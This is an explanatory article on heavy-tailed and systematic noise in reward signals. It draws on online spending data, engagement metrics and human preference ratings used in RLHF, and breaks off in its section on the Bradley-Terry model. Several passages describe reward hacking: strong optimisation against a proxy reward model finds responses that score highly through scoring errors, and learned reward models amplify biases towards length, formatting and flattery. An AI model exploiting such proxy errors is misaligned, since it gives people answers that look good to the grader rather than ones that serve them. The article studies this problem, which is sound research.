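# Heavy-tailed noise in human feedback and reward signals: where it occurs and what it does to learning algorithms

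## Tails, sub-Gaussian noise and learning from rewards

Heavy-tailed noise is random variation in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. It matters in machine learning because many algorithms learn from noisy rewards, which are numbers that grade what the algorithm has just done, such as a click, a purchase, a star rating or a score from another network. Most of the mathematical guarantees for these algorithms assume that extreme values are exponentially rare, so that the average of a modest sample is close to the true average. If that assumption fails, one enormous reward can make a poor action look like the best one for a long time. An algorithm that searches hard for high scores may also find behaviour that scores well because of large scoring errors rather than because it is good.

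### Light and heavy tails

The tail function of a random quantity X is the probability that X exceeds x, written P(X > x). It falls towards zero as x grows, and the distributions in this subject differ in how fast it falls. Below are the probabilities that a value lies more than 10 units out and more than 20 units out under three of these distributions.

| Distribution | Tail for large x | Beyond 10 | Beyond 20 |
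|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, variance 1) | roughly exp(−x²/2) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| Laplace (scale 1) | ½ exp(−x) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pareto (minimum 1, tail index 2) | x⁻² | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The Laplace distribution is two exponential curves back to back, and the Pareto distribution is the power law that the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe wealth. Going from 10 to 20 divides the Laplace probability by about 22,000 but the Pareto probability by only 4, and every further doubling divides the Pareto probability by 4 again. The comparison is slightly unfair because the three distributions do not have the same spread, but stretching the normal curve only moves the point where it starts to fall steeply.

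*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than exp(−μx) for every rate μ > 0. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the exponential, which is the borderline case. Some writers reserve "heavy-tailed" for power laws or for distributions with infinite variance. The definition used here includes both, as well as the lognormal distribution (the exponential of a normal variable).

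Why draw the line at the exponential? The reason is technical but important. The moment generating function of X is the average of exp(sX), and Nair and colleagues prove that it is infinite for every positive s exactly when X is heavy-tailed. The usual way to bound the chance of an extreme value, the Chernoff bound, starts from

P(X > x) ≤ exp(−sx) · E[exp(sX)].

With an infinite factor on the right, the inequality is true and useless. The standard confidence bounds for bandit algorithms fail at this step.

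Those bounds usually assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. This is a stronger assumption than a light tail. For noise with mean zero, it means that E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, where σ stands in for the standard deviation. Every bounded quantity satisfies this condition, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) notes. The average of n independent rewards is also sub-Gaussian, with σ/√n in place of σ. The Chernoff argument then limits the chance that the average exceeds its mean by more than t to exp(−nt²/(2σ²)). With σ = 1 and 100 rewards, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than 0.5 is at most 4 in a million.

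Sub-exponential noise has tails of order exp(−bx) at most, for some positive b, so it is the same thing as noise with two light tails. (The spelling is treacherous. Many probabilists use "subexponential" for a class of *heavy*-tailed distributions, almost the opposite meaning.) Sub-Weibull noise extends the scale further. In the convention of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, X is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if, for some constant K,

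P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−(x/K)^θ).

Setting θ = 2 gives the sub-Gaussian class and θ = 1 the sub-exponential class, while a θ below 1 allows some heavy tails but not all. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) shows that all powers of a sub-Weibull variable have finite averages, which rules out power laws. The lognormal is also outside the class, even though all its powers have finite averages. The paper uses the reciprocal of θ as its parameter, so its sub-Gaussian value is ½ and a larger value means a heavier tail.

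### Which averages exist

A power-law tail has the form x^(−a), up to a constant. The exponent a is its tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The moment of order p, which is the average of |X|^p, is finite if p is less than a and infinite otherwise. The mean is therefore finite only if a is greater than 1, and the variance only if a is greater than 2. Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has tail index 3, so its variance is finite but its third absolute moment is infinite.

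A distribution can have a finite mean and an infinite variance. One example is the Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and index 1.5. If we split its range into the intervals 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, the typical value doubles from one interval to the next, while the probability is divided by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Each interval's contribution to the mean (value times probability) is therefore about 0.71 times that of the one before, so the total converges, here to 3. The variance depends on the squared values, which grow fourfold per interval while the probability falls 2.8-fold. Each interval therefore contributes about 1.41 times as much as the one before, and the sum grows without bound.

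The variance of any actual sample is finite, but it keeps jumping upwards as new extremes arrive. The sample mean still converges to the true mean, but slowly. For a tail index of 1.5, its typical error shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so cutting the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times under finite variance.

To cover such cases, theorists replace the sub-Gaussian assumption with a moment condition. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) assume only that rewards have a finite moment of order 1+ε for some ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1. When ε = 1, this means the variance is finite. A Pareto reward with index 1.5 meets the condition for any ε below 0.5.

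### Estimating a tail from data

Analysts have to estimate the tail index from extreme values, which are by definition rare. Two diagnostics recur in the literature on rewards.

A quantile-quantile plot shows the sorted data against the values that a reference distribution would give at the same ranks. If the data follow the reference, apart from shift and scale, the points lie near a straight line. For example, in a sample of 1,000 draws from a Pareto distribution with index 2, the 100th-largest, 10th-largest and largest draws should be around 3.2, 10 and 32. The values from an exponential reference at those ranks are about 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. The exponential values rise by equal steps of 2.3, while the draws rise by about 7 and then 22, so the curve bends upward. Data with a tail lighter than the exponential bend the other way. A normal reference is less useful for telling heavy tails from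 light ones, since even Laplace data, which are light-tailed, curve away from it.

The Hill estimator gives a numerical estimate of the tail index a. If X follows a Pareto law above a threshold u, then log(X/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The estimator therefore takes the k largest observations, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, which serves as the threshold, and averages the natural logarithms of the ratios. The reciprocal of that average is the estimate of a. For example, if the threshold is 10 and the values above it are 12, 15, 20 and 40, the ratios are 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, and their logarithms are 0.182, 0.405, 0.693 and 1.386. The mean is 0.667, so the estimated tail index is about 1.5. Taken at face value, this implies a distribution with a finite mean and infinite variance.

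Four points are weak evidence, though. For an exact Pareto tail, the standard deviation of the mean log-ratio is its true value divided by √k, according to *Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025). Here that is about 0.33, so one standard deviation either way gives an index anywhere from 1, where the mean becomes infinite, to 3, where the variance is finite. The estimate also depends heavily on the largest value. If that had been 20 instead of 40, the estimated index would have been just above 2, which implies a finite variance. Separating an index of 1.5 from 2 by two standard deviations takes about 64 values above the threshold. If the power law holds only in the top 5% of the data, that requires nearly 1,300 observations.

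Lowering the threshold adds points, but some come from the body of the distribution, where the power law does not hold, and this biases the estimate. Users commonly plot the estimate against k and look for a plateau. Many existing rules for choosing k depend on assumptions about how quickly the tail approaches a power law, which users can hardly check. Lederer and colleagues, who describe the choice of k as notoriously difficult, propose a rule that avoids these assumptions.

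The Hill estimator returns a tail index even when the data don't follow a power law. Applied to the top 1% of a large exponential sample, it gives an index of about 5.5. It can also overestimate the index, which makes tails look lighter than they are. In simulations in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, the estimate was well above 2 for distributions whose true index was just below 2, so an estimate somewhat above 2 doesn't prove that the variance is finite.

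Papers also define "tail index" differently. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) uses the term for a, as here, while Lederer and colleagues use it for the reciprocal, which is 0.667 in the example. A reported "tail index of 0.5" could therefore mean a = 0.5, where the distribution has no mean, or a = 2, at the border of finite variance.

Nair and colleagues advise against relying on any one method. They write that in field after field, early researchers announced heavy tails based on flawed statistics, and later work confirmed some of the findings and rejected others, including claims about the internet graph and the power network. Measurements of heavy-tailed rewards deserve the same suspicion, particularly when the sample is small. At a value of 10, a standard lognormal and a Pareto with index 2 both have a tail probability of about 1%. At 1,000, the Pareto's tail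 probability is about 400,000 times larger, but few data sets extend that far into the tail.

### Bandits, decision processes and human feedback

The simplest setting for learning from rewards is the bandit problem. A learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, sees a noisy reward for the chosen action only, and tries to maximize its total reward. For example, a news site testing headlines has to show each one often enough to learn its average appeal, but it loses clicks by showing weak ones. Regret is the expected reward lost by not taking the best action from the start. If one headline draws clicks from 5% of readers and another from 4%, showing the weaker one 300 times produces a regret of 3 clicks. Good algorithms need reliable estimates of each action's mean reward to keep regret growing much more slowly than the number of rounds.

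In a Markov decision process, each action in a given state yields a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A bandit is the special case with a single state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. Reinforcement learning is the search for a high-value policy from experience. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, assume "without loss of generality" that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every value is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards with known bounds can be rescaled to fit this range, but unbounded rewards cannot, so the assumption does lose generality when rewards are unbounded.

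Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same methods to language models, whose actions are words and whose goal nobody can write as a formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two responses is better, and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Finally, developers train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well.

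The last step normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, because the reward model learned from ordinary responses and is less reliable on strange ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the objective as the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable training has made them. A policy that abandons half of its former responses (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Lambert notes that RLHF is now only one part of what follows a language model's initial training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It is the part that relies on noisy data and on a proxy for the real objective.

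### True reward, proxy error and systematic noise

Strictly speaking, a bounded reward is never heavy-tailed, because its tail is zero beyond the bound. Star ratings, clicks and pass-or-fail checks are all bounded. So are the scores from a reward model that takes texts of limited length, because it has finitely many possible inputs and so a highest score. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward "effectively heavy-tailed" if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

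The looser notion is the useful one in practice. Suppose purchases are mostly around $20 but can reach $10,000. They are bounded, hence sub-Gaussian, so the textbook bound is valid. But if it uses only the range, it requires about 184 million purchases to estimate the mean to within a dollar at 95% confidence, which is too many for the guarantee to be useful.

Three different problems are called noisy or heavy-tailed reward, and they need different treatment. An algorithm optimises a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the true utility (what people actually want) and X is the error.

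The true reward V may itself be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose proper reward is profit. Financial returns have heavy tails, and the owner cares about the rare huge gains and losses. The difficulty here is estimation. Clipping the rewards to a fixed range would make learning smoother but would also remove the agent's reason to account for a crash.

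In other cases the error X is heavy-tailed, so some responses receive enormous scores that have nothing to do with their quality. These extreme scores are not worth preserving, and the harder an algorithm optimises, the more of them it finds. A plot of U shows the tail of the sum but not whether it comes from quality or error, so cutting off the top scores could discard the best responses or the largest scoring errors.

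Systematic noise is error whose mean or spread depends on what is being rated, and it can occur without a heavy tail. If raters give long answers an extra half star regardless of content, no rating is extreme, but collecting ten thousand more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

Selection can also fail when only the spread of the error depends on utility, as in an example from Kwa and colleagues. True utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error has mean zero at every level of utility, but its standard deviation is 2 for middling responses (utility between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. If only responses that score above 10 are kept, almost all of them are middling, because a true utility of 10 is a one-in-10²³ event, while a middling response needs an error of 9 or slightly more, which is roughly a one-in-a-million event. Kwa and colleagues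 give the average utility of the kept responses as zero in the limit of ever higher cuts. The exact limit is 1, because very high scores favour the upper edge of the middling band, but with either value, raising the cut eventually stops improving the responses. If the error had been equally light-tailed but independent of utility, raising the cut would have raised the average utility without limit.

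## Heavy tails measured in user behaviour and spending

Most published measurements of heavy-tailed rewards come from companies that sell things or show posts online, usually as a by-product of A/B testing. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares an average, such as spending per user. A bandit algorithm with two actions makes the same comparison repeatedly, so noise that distorts the test results also distorts the algorithm's estimates. Analysts check for such noise with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. Any statistically significant difference is then a false positive, which should occur in 5% of tests at the usual 5% significance level.

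### A few big spenders

ShareChat, an Indian social media company, sells virtual currency that users give to creators during live streams. Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*, looked at how much each user spends on this currency. The top 0.01% of users, about 100 people in an experiment with a million users, dominate the variance in spending.

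Suppose each group has 100,000 users who spend $1 on average, with a standard deviation of $5, and one group also contains a user who spends $5,000. That user raises the group's mean by about 5%. The variance rises from 25 to about 275, because it depends on squared amounts, so one user accounts for 91% of it. If this user arrived early, a bandit algorithm would favour whichever version it had shown them.

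At ShareChat, an experiment on 10% of traffic could reliably detect only effects of at least about 136% of mean spending, so a change that doubled revenue could have gone unnoticed.

In *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, Wang and Burke (2019) analysed two weeks of spending in a sample of ten million eBay customers, most of whom bought nothing. Among the buyers, 89% spent less than $200. The top 1% spent between $1,250 and a couple of hundred thousand dollars each and accounted for 28% of all spending. They warn that these figures do not represent eBay's actual sales. Wang and Burke fitted a power law to the tail, and the Hill estimator gave an index between 1 and 2, which implies infinite variance.

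They then ran 1,000 A/A tests with two million customers in each group. The measured difference had a standard deviation of 3.75% of mean spending, so the test could detect only gains of about 7.5% or more. Detecting a gain of 1.5% would take 25 times as many customers if the variance is finite, and about 125 times as many if the tail index is 1.5. These tests probably understate how much the difference varies, because both groups came from the same ten million records and no simulated customer could spend more than the biggest spender in them.

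A metric can be very noisy without having a heavy tail. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2016) reports that many outcomes have such a high standard deviation relative to their mean that even a very large service may not have enough data. This can happen simply because the outcome is rare. If one user in 1,000 buys a subscription, a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation about 32 times its mean. That reward is still sub-Gaussian, and its average converges at the usual rate.

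### Too few false positives, or too many

At ShareChat, heavy tails mostly made false positives rarer. Pokharna and colleagues ran thousands of simulated A/A tests using between 1% and 50% of the platform's traffic, and the false positive rate was 2–4% instead of 5%. In theory, the test statistic (the difference in means divided by its standard error) should follow a standard normal distribution, but it began to converge only at about 20% of traffic, and the match was satisfactory only at 50%.

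This happens because an extreme user inflates the standard error along with the difference. Suppose each group has n users and the $5,000 spender's amount grows to a huge value M. The difference in means approaches M/n. The variance in that group approaches M²/n, and the standard error is the square root of the variance divided by n, so it also approaches M/n. The test statistic therefore approaches 1 as M grows, which is below the 1.96 required for significance.

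Several extreme users can still cause a false positive if they land in the same group. Four equally big spenders all land in the same group one time in eight, which makes the statistic 2. In a very heavy tail, the top spender often spends far more than the others, which brings the statistic back towards 1. The balance between these effects varies, and so do the reported rates. Pokharna and colleagues also report 1–7% for another set of simulations and 1.0% for live tests, but just over 40 live experiments are too few to measure so small a rate.

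A positive result is good evidence only if it is much more likely with a real effect than without one. If the test comes out positive 3% of the time without an effect and 4% of the time with one, a positive result is almost no evidence of an effect. The paper is therefore wrong to say at one point that the low false positive rate makes any significant result highly trustworthy. It later corrects this view and calls a rate far below 5% "essentially uninformative".

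When the groups differ in size, false positives favour the larger group more often than the smaller one. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of this imbalance in *Beyond Normality* and checked it against data from a large online platform. The smaller group usually misses the rare heavy users, so its mean and estimated variance are too low. This makes the larger group look better than it is and the standard error of the difference too small. If the smaller group does include a heavy user, its mean jumps, but so does its standard error, which makes a false positive in its favour less likely.

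One metric Gong and colleagues studied was the number of videos each user uploads. About 5–10% of users upload 60–70% of the videos, and the skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a normal distribution, is 14.94. They repeatedly drew a control group and a treatment group five times as large from the same data. With 9,000 users in total, the test wrongly favoured the treatment 5.0% of the time and the control 1.2% of the time, when both figures should have been 2.5%. The total of 6.2% is close to the expected 5%, so checking only the total would miss most of the problem.

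Their simplest formula gives the sample size that keeps each side within one percentage point of its target. For a 5:1 split, this is about 229 times the squared skewness, or 51,094 users for video uploads. A refined version that also uses the fourth moment lowers this to 35,042. For the length of live streams, which has a skewness of 5.09, it gives 9,361 users at a 10:1 split. Gong and colleagues add that some metrics, such as the number of fans who follow a streamer, can require hundreds of millions of users, but they don't report the skewness of those metrics.

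In these experiments the control was the smaller group. But companies often give a risky new version to fewer users, and the formula predicts that the test will then too often find the new version worse. Bandit algorithms constantly face the same problem, because an action tried only a few times has probably not yet produced its rare large rewards and so tends to look worse than it is.

The formula applies only when the fourth moment is finite, and the refined version needs a finite sixth moment. For a power law with an index below 3, the true skewness is not finite, so the sample skewness keeps growing as data come in, and the required sample size grows with it.

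Capping large purchases, the usual fix for heavy-tailed spending, can produce too many false positives if each group gets its own cap. Wang and Burke capped purchases at the 99th percentile of each group, and the two caps could differ by over $100. Of 500 A/A tests, 79 were significant at the 10% level, when about 50 should have been. With a single cap for both groups, 46 were significant.

Heavy users also cause systematic noise, an error that adding more users does not remove. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day experiment reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of whom are heavy users, although heavy users are only half of the population. In their model, the bias is inversely proportional to the length of the experiment and does not depend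 on the number of users.

### Popularity and attention

In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the tails of several engagement metrics at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The data cover recent stories (short posts) with little engagement history. Each log-log plot shows the share of stories that exceed a given value of the metric, so a power law with index a appears as a straight line with slope −a.

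The number of views per story follows such a line, with a slope of about −1.5. If the line continues beyond the data, views have a finite mean and infinite variance. The curves for view time, favourites and sends bend downward, as a lognormal's would, with the slope steepening from 3–4 to 6–7 at the far end of the data. Rates with a natural ceiling, such as the share of viewers who finish a story, look bounded.

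These plots are weaker evidence about reward noise than they seem. Each engagement figure is an average over a story's viewers, which smooths out extremes, and Snap's ranking system chose which stories to show. More importantly, the plots compare different stories. If a recommender's action is to show a particular story, the plots measure how the average reward varies *between* actions, while the heavy-tail assumption in bandit theory concerns the noise in the reward from a *single* action. A catalogue can contain a few extremely popular stories even though no single viewing lasts longer than the story.

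The same distinction applies to work on the value of product changes. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) showed in *A/B Testing* that the best testing strategy depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare large successes. In a later version, they measured the tail of the true effects in experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and found it extremely fat. In that case a company should test many ideas on small samples. The noise in each test could still be light-tailed.

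Spending data show how much rewards vary across all users, but an algorithm that knows a user's history can predict some of that variation. At ShareChat, adjusting for earlier spending removed about 48% of the variance. For a bandit algorithm with access to that history, only the remaining variation is noise, and its tail could be lighter than that of raw spending.

### Power law or lognormal?

Shen and colleagues describe power laws and lognormals as "famously hard to distinguish in data". On logarithmic axes, the tail of a lognormal is roughly a parabola. If the distribution is wide, the parabola is wide too, and a short stretch of it looks like the straight line of a power law.

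In the eBay data, for example, about 11% of buyers spent more than $200, and 1% spent more than $1,250. A power law through these two points has an index of 1.3 and therefore infinite variance. A lognormal through the same points has a median of $26, and all its moments are finite. Under this lognormal, the top 1% of buyers would account for about 25% of spending, close to the actual 28%. The Hill estimator would not show which distribution is right either, because when applied to the top 1% of this lognormal, it gives an index of about 1.8, which wrongly implies infinite variance.

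The two curves separate only further out in the tail. With a million buyers, say, the biggest spender would typically spend around $70,000 under the lognormal and around $1.4 million under the power law. The actual maximum, which is a single observation, was between the two at a couple of hundred thousand dollars.

ShareChat's spending data are just as ambiguous. Pokharna and colleagues describe spending as "power-law-like", but they also found that taking logarithms brought the data closest to a normal distribution, as expected if spending is lognormal. That result mostly reflects the bulk of users, so it is weak evidence about the top 0.01%.

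The standard sub-Gaussian bounds apply to neither a lognormal nor a power-law reward, since both have heavy tails. But a lognormal reward has finite variance, so it satisfies the moment condition with ε = 1, while a power law with index 1.3 satisfies it only for ε below 0.3. Cutting the error of a sample mean tenfold eventually takes 100 times as much data for the lognormal and roughly 20,000 times as much for the power law. An algorithm that assumes ε = 1 loses its guarantee if the reward follows the power law. Assuming ε = 0.2 keeps the guarantee in both cases but makes the algorithm needlessly cautious if the reward is lognormal.

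In other problems the difference hardly matters in practice. Shen and colleagues modelled a recommender that always shows the best available match, and studied what happens when it has fewer stories to choose from. Under a power law, the expected quality of the best of n candidates grows like n^(1/a), so keeping a fraction p of the candidates lowers it by a fraction 1 − p^(1/a), whatever the size of the pool. Under a lognormal, this fraction shrinks as the pool grows.

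In an experiment at Snap, viewers with access to 10% of creators instead of 70% spent 12.3% less time on new content and finished 19.0% fewer of these stories. Fitting the power-law formula gives an index of about 15 for view time and 9 for completions, high enough that the variance would be finite. One comparison cannot show which law is correct, because any formula with one adjustable number will fit it. But under the lognormal alternative, a pool 100 times larger would only reduce the 19% loss to about 17%, so the company would plan its experiments in much the same way under either law.

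### The usual examples

Papers on heavy-tailed bandits commonly motivate the problem with finance, advertising and recommendation. The evidence for these examples is uneven.

Finance has the longest record of measuring heavy tails. Estimates of the tail index of daily stock returns are often around 3, which implies finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. Sub-Gaussian bounds then don't apply, but the moment condition with ε = 1 would be enough. The main caveat is that the Hill estimator can overestimate the index. Large price moves also tend to cluster, which violates the usual bandit assumption that rewards from the same action are independent.

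In recommendation, the clearest power law is in popularity, which describes differences between items. In advertising, the reward is often a click or a purchase recorded as 0 or 1, which cannot have a heavy tail. The amount spent can be heavy-tailed, as in the eBay and ShareChat data. The delay between an ad and the purchase that follows it may also be heavy-tailed, but papers on these delays use the term loosely.

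Many of the claims about delays go back to Chapelle's work on data from the advertising company Criteo. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), he noted that purchases can come up to a month after the ad. Blanchet, Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, cite his finding that more than 10% of conversions (purchases or other desired actions) had delays of at least two weeks. They add that the delays closely follow an exponential distribution "and hence" have heavy tails, but the exponential is light-tailed by the standard definition. Their theorems assume that the chance of a delay exceeding its mean by x is at most exp(−x^(1+q)/(2σ²)) for some q ≥ 0. The heaviest tail this allows is the exponential (q = 0), so the results don't cover heavy-tailed delays. The rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1.

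The exponential fit is disputed. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point to a figure in Chapelle's paper as evidence that delays are often periodic rather than exponential. Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, describe the delays Google deals with as long-tailed. They add that the distribution differs between advertisers, changes over time and often fits no standard family.

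Differences between advertisers could make pooled delays look heavy-tailed even if each advertiser's delays were exponential. Suppose half of all purchases come from advertisers with a mean delay of one hour and half from advertisers with a mean delay of ten days. The pooled distribution has far more long delays than an exponential with the same median, but its tail eventually decays exponentially at the slower group's rate.

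Long delays harm learning differently from large rewards. Yoshikawa and Imai explain that an algorithm mislabels users who will buy later if it counts every click without a purchase so far as a failure. Recent ads then look worse than older ones, and more clicks do not correct the error unless the algorithm also waits longer or models the delay.

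## Noise in human ratings and comparisons

The star ratings and pairwise choices used to train AI systems are bounded, unlike spending. A label of 0 or 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ at most ½, and a five-star rating is sub-Gaussian with σ at most 2, however careless the rater is. Averages over many independent ratings therefore converge quickly, though possibly to the wrong value.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner given a score from 0 to K−1 at the end of each episode has regret that grows roughly like √N over N episodes. However, the bound includes constants that make it grow exponentially with the allowed size of the reward parameters, and the experiments leave those constants out of the confidence intervals. The proof also defines the goal as the average score, so a bias that all raters share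 counts as part of the goal.

Errors in bounded feedback are mostly flipped labels, where a rater picks the response they like less, and biases that push many raters the same way. The amount of error also varies between raters and between questions. Heavy tails can enter only through open-ended scales or through the hidden utility behind a choice. If raters say how many dollars an answer is worth to them, a few may name enormous sums. Hidden utility can vary wildly even when the only choices are A and B.

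### How often people agree

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's κ, Fleiss' κ or Krippendorff's α, which are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people choose between two equally popular options and agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.6.

Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of raters judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time (α = 0.118). In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations, and κ was 0.52 overall but 0.78 for one of the easier match-ups. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% on 300 pairs of chatbot responses, above the 60–75% it cites from earlier work.

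Some of this disagreement is only about when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators judged the same 120 pairs. After the researchers dropped the annotator who agreed least with the others, agreement among the other five was α = 0.47. In 63% of the remaining disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with κ between 0.59 and 0.83.

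When different people disagree about a comparison, the cause may be carelessness or a difference in taste. Asking the same person twice separates the two better, but few datasets do it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. That is the rate we would expect if each person had a fixed preference and independently reported the opposite 20% of the time in each session (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The 20% is a rough estimate because some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and others may have remembered their first answer.

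Choices that people had first called "much better" held up 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". We would expect this if errors are more common on close calls, but the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors.

Published agreement figures can also reflect how the researchers cleaned the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3. But the researchers collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even those three differed by more than 2 points. Selection like this can produce agreement even when the judgements are random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them always agree. A finer scale weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *HelpSteer2* (2024),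 which describes an earlier dataset, reports that κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the raw annotations to 0.706 after selection and quality checks, and to 0.791 after further filtering.

The spread of the ratings also differed between the two companies that supplied annotators for HelpSteer3. Annotators from one company mostly called a response "better", while annotators from the other more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the second group had easier prompts.

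Filtering out disputed pairs can remove real differences in taste along with the mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators diverged on 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts, so that developers could study such differences instead of averaging them away. Ten votes show how evenly opinion splits on a prompt, but not whether the split comes from stable tastes or careless clicks. Repeat judgements by the same people would help distinguish the two.

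### Length, style and confidence

The best-documented bias in comparisons is towards longer answers, but its size varies a lot. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, where they did so in 85.6% of judgements of relevance. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses were barely longer on average than rejected ones (956 characters against 940).

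Raters may have good reason to prefer a longer answer, since it may contain more useful information. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and quality in legal work. The researchers regenerated the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, then had returning annotators judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' original preference for the better answer, measured above chance, was associated with length. For example, if annotators had picked the better answer 70% of the time, about 13 of the 20 points above chance would be associated with length. The researchers caution that this is not purely bias, because careful legal answers may have to be long.

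The harm is clearer in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers people preferred were longer and scored lower on safety-critical criteria.

Annotators' choices also vary with formatting and tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one response was formatted as a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These are correlations, and the structured answers may have been better, so the researchers also rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and had three people judge each pair. Averaged over five features, the correlation between exaggeration and preference was slightly negative for people (−0.12) but positive for a reward model (+0.36). At least some of the bias in trained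 systems therefore comes from reward models amplifying patterns in the labels.

The evidence on flattery conflicts in a similar way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. But people who compared Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs chose the flattering answer only about half the time.

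Public voting sites have less control over who votes and how. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that voters may favour long, confident or emoji-rich answers and may not read both, but it doesn't measure these biases. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* estimates such effects with a logistic regression of votes on answer length, formatting, sentiment and emoji. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, so a one-unit increase in the length measure would turn an even contest into a 56–44 one. Controlling for style and sentiment lowered Grok-3's ranking and raised Claude 3.7's.

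In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted features automatically from seven preference datasets, rather than starting from a list of suspected biases as all the studies above did. They found that a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the preference signal they could predict. This method makes biases easier to find, but someone still has to decide which features people should care about.

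*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) shows that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first. This can happen without a heavy tail, because a few ordinary votes can decide the order when the leading models are nearly tied. Rankings based on expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts were more robust than those from public voting.

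### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into rewards, researchers need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A gap of zero gives an even split, and a gap of 2.20 gives A 90% of the choices. If a fraction p of people choose A, the inferred gap is log(p/(1−p)). Some versions divide the gap by a temperature, and a higher temperature brings the choices closer to an even split.

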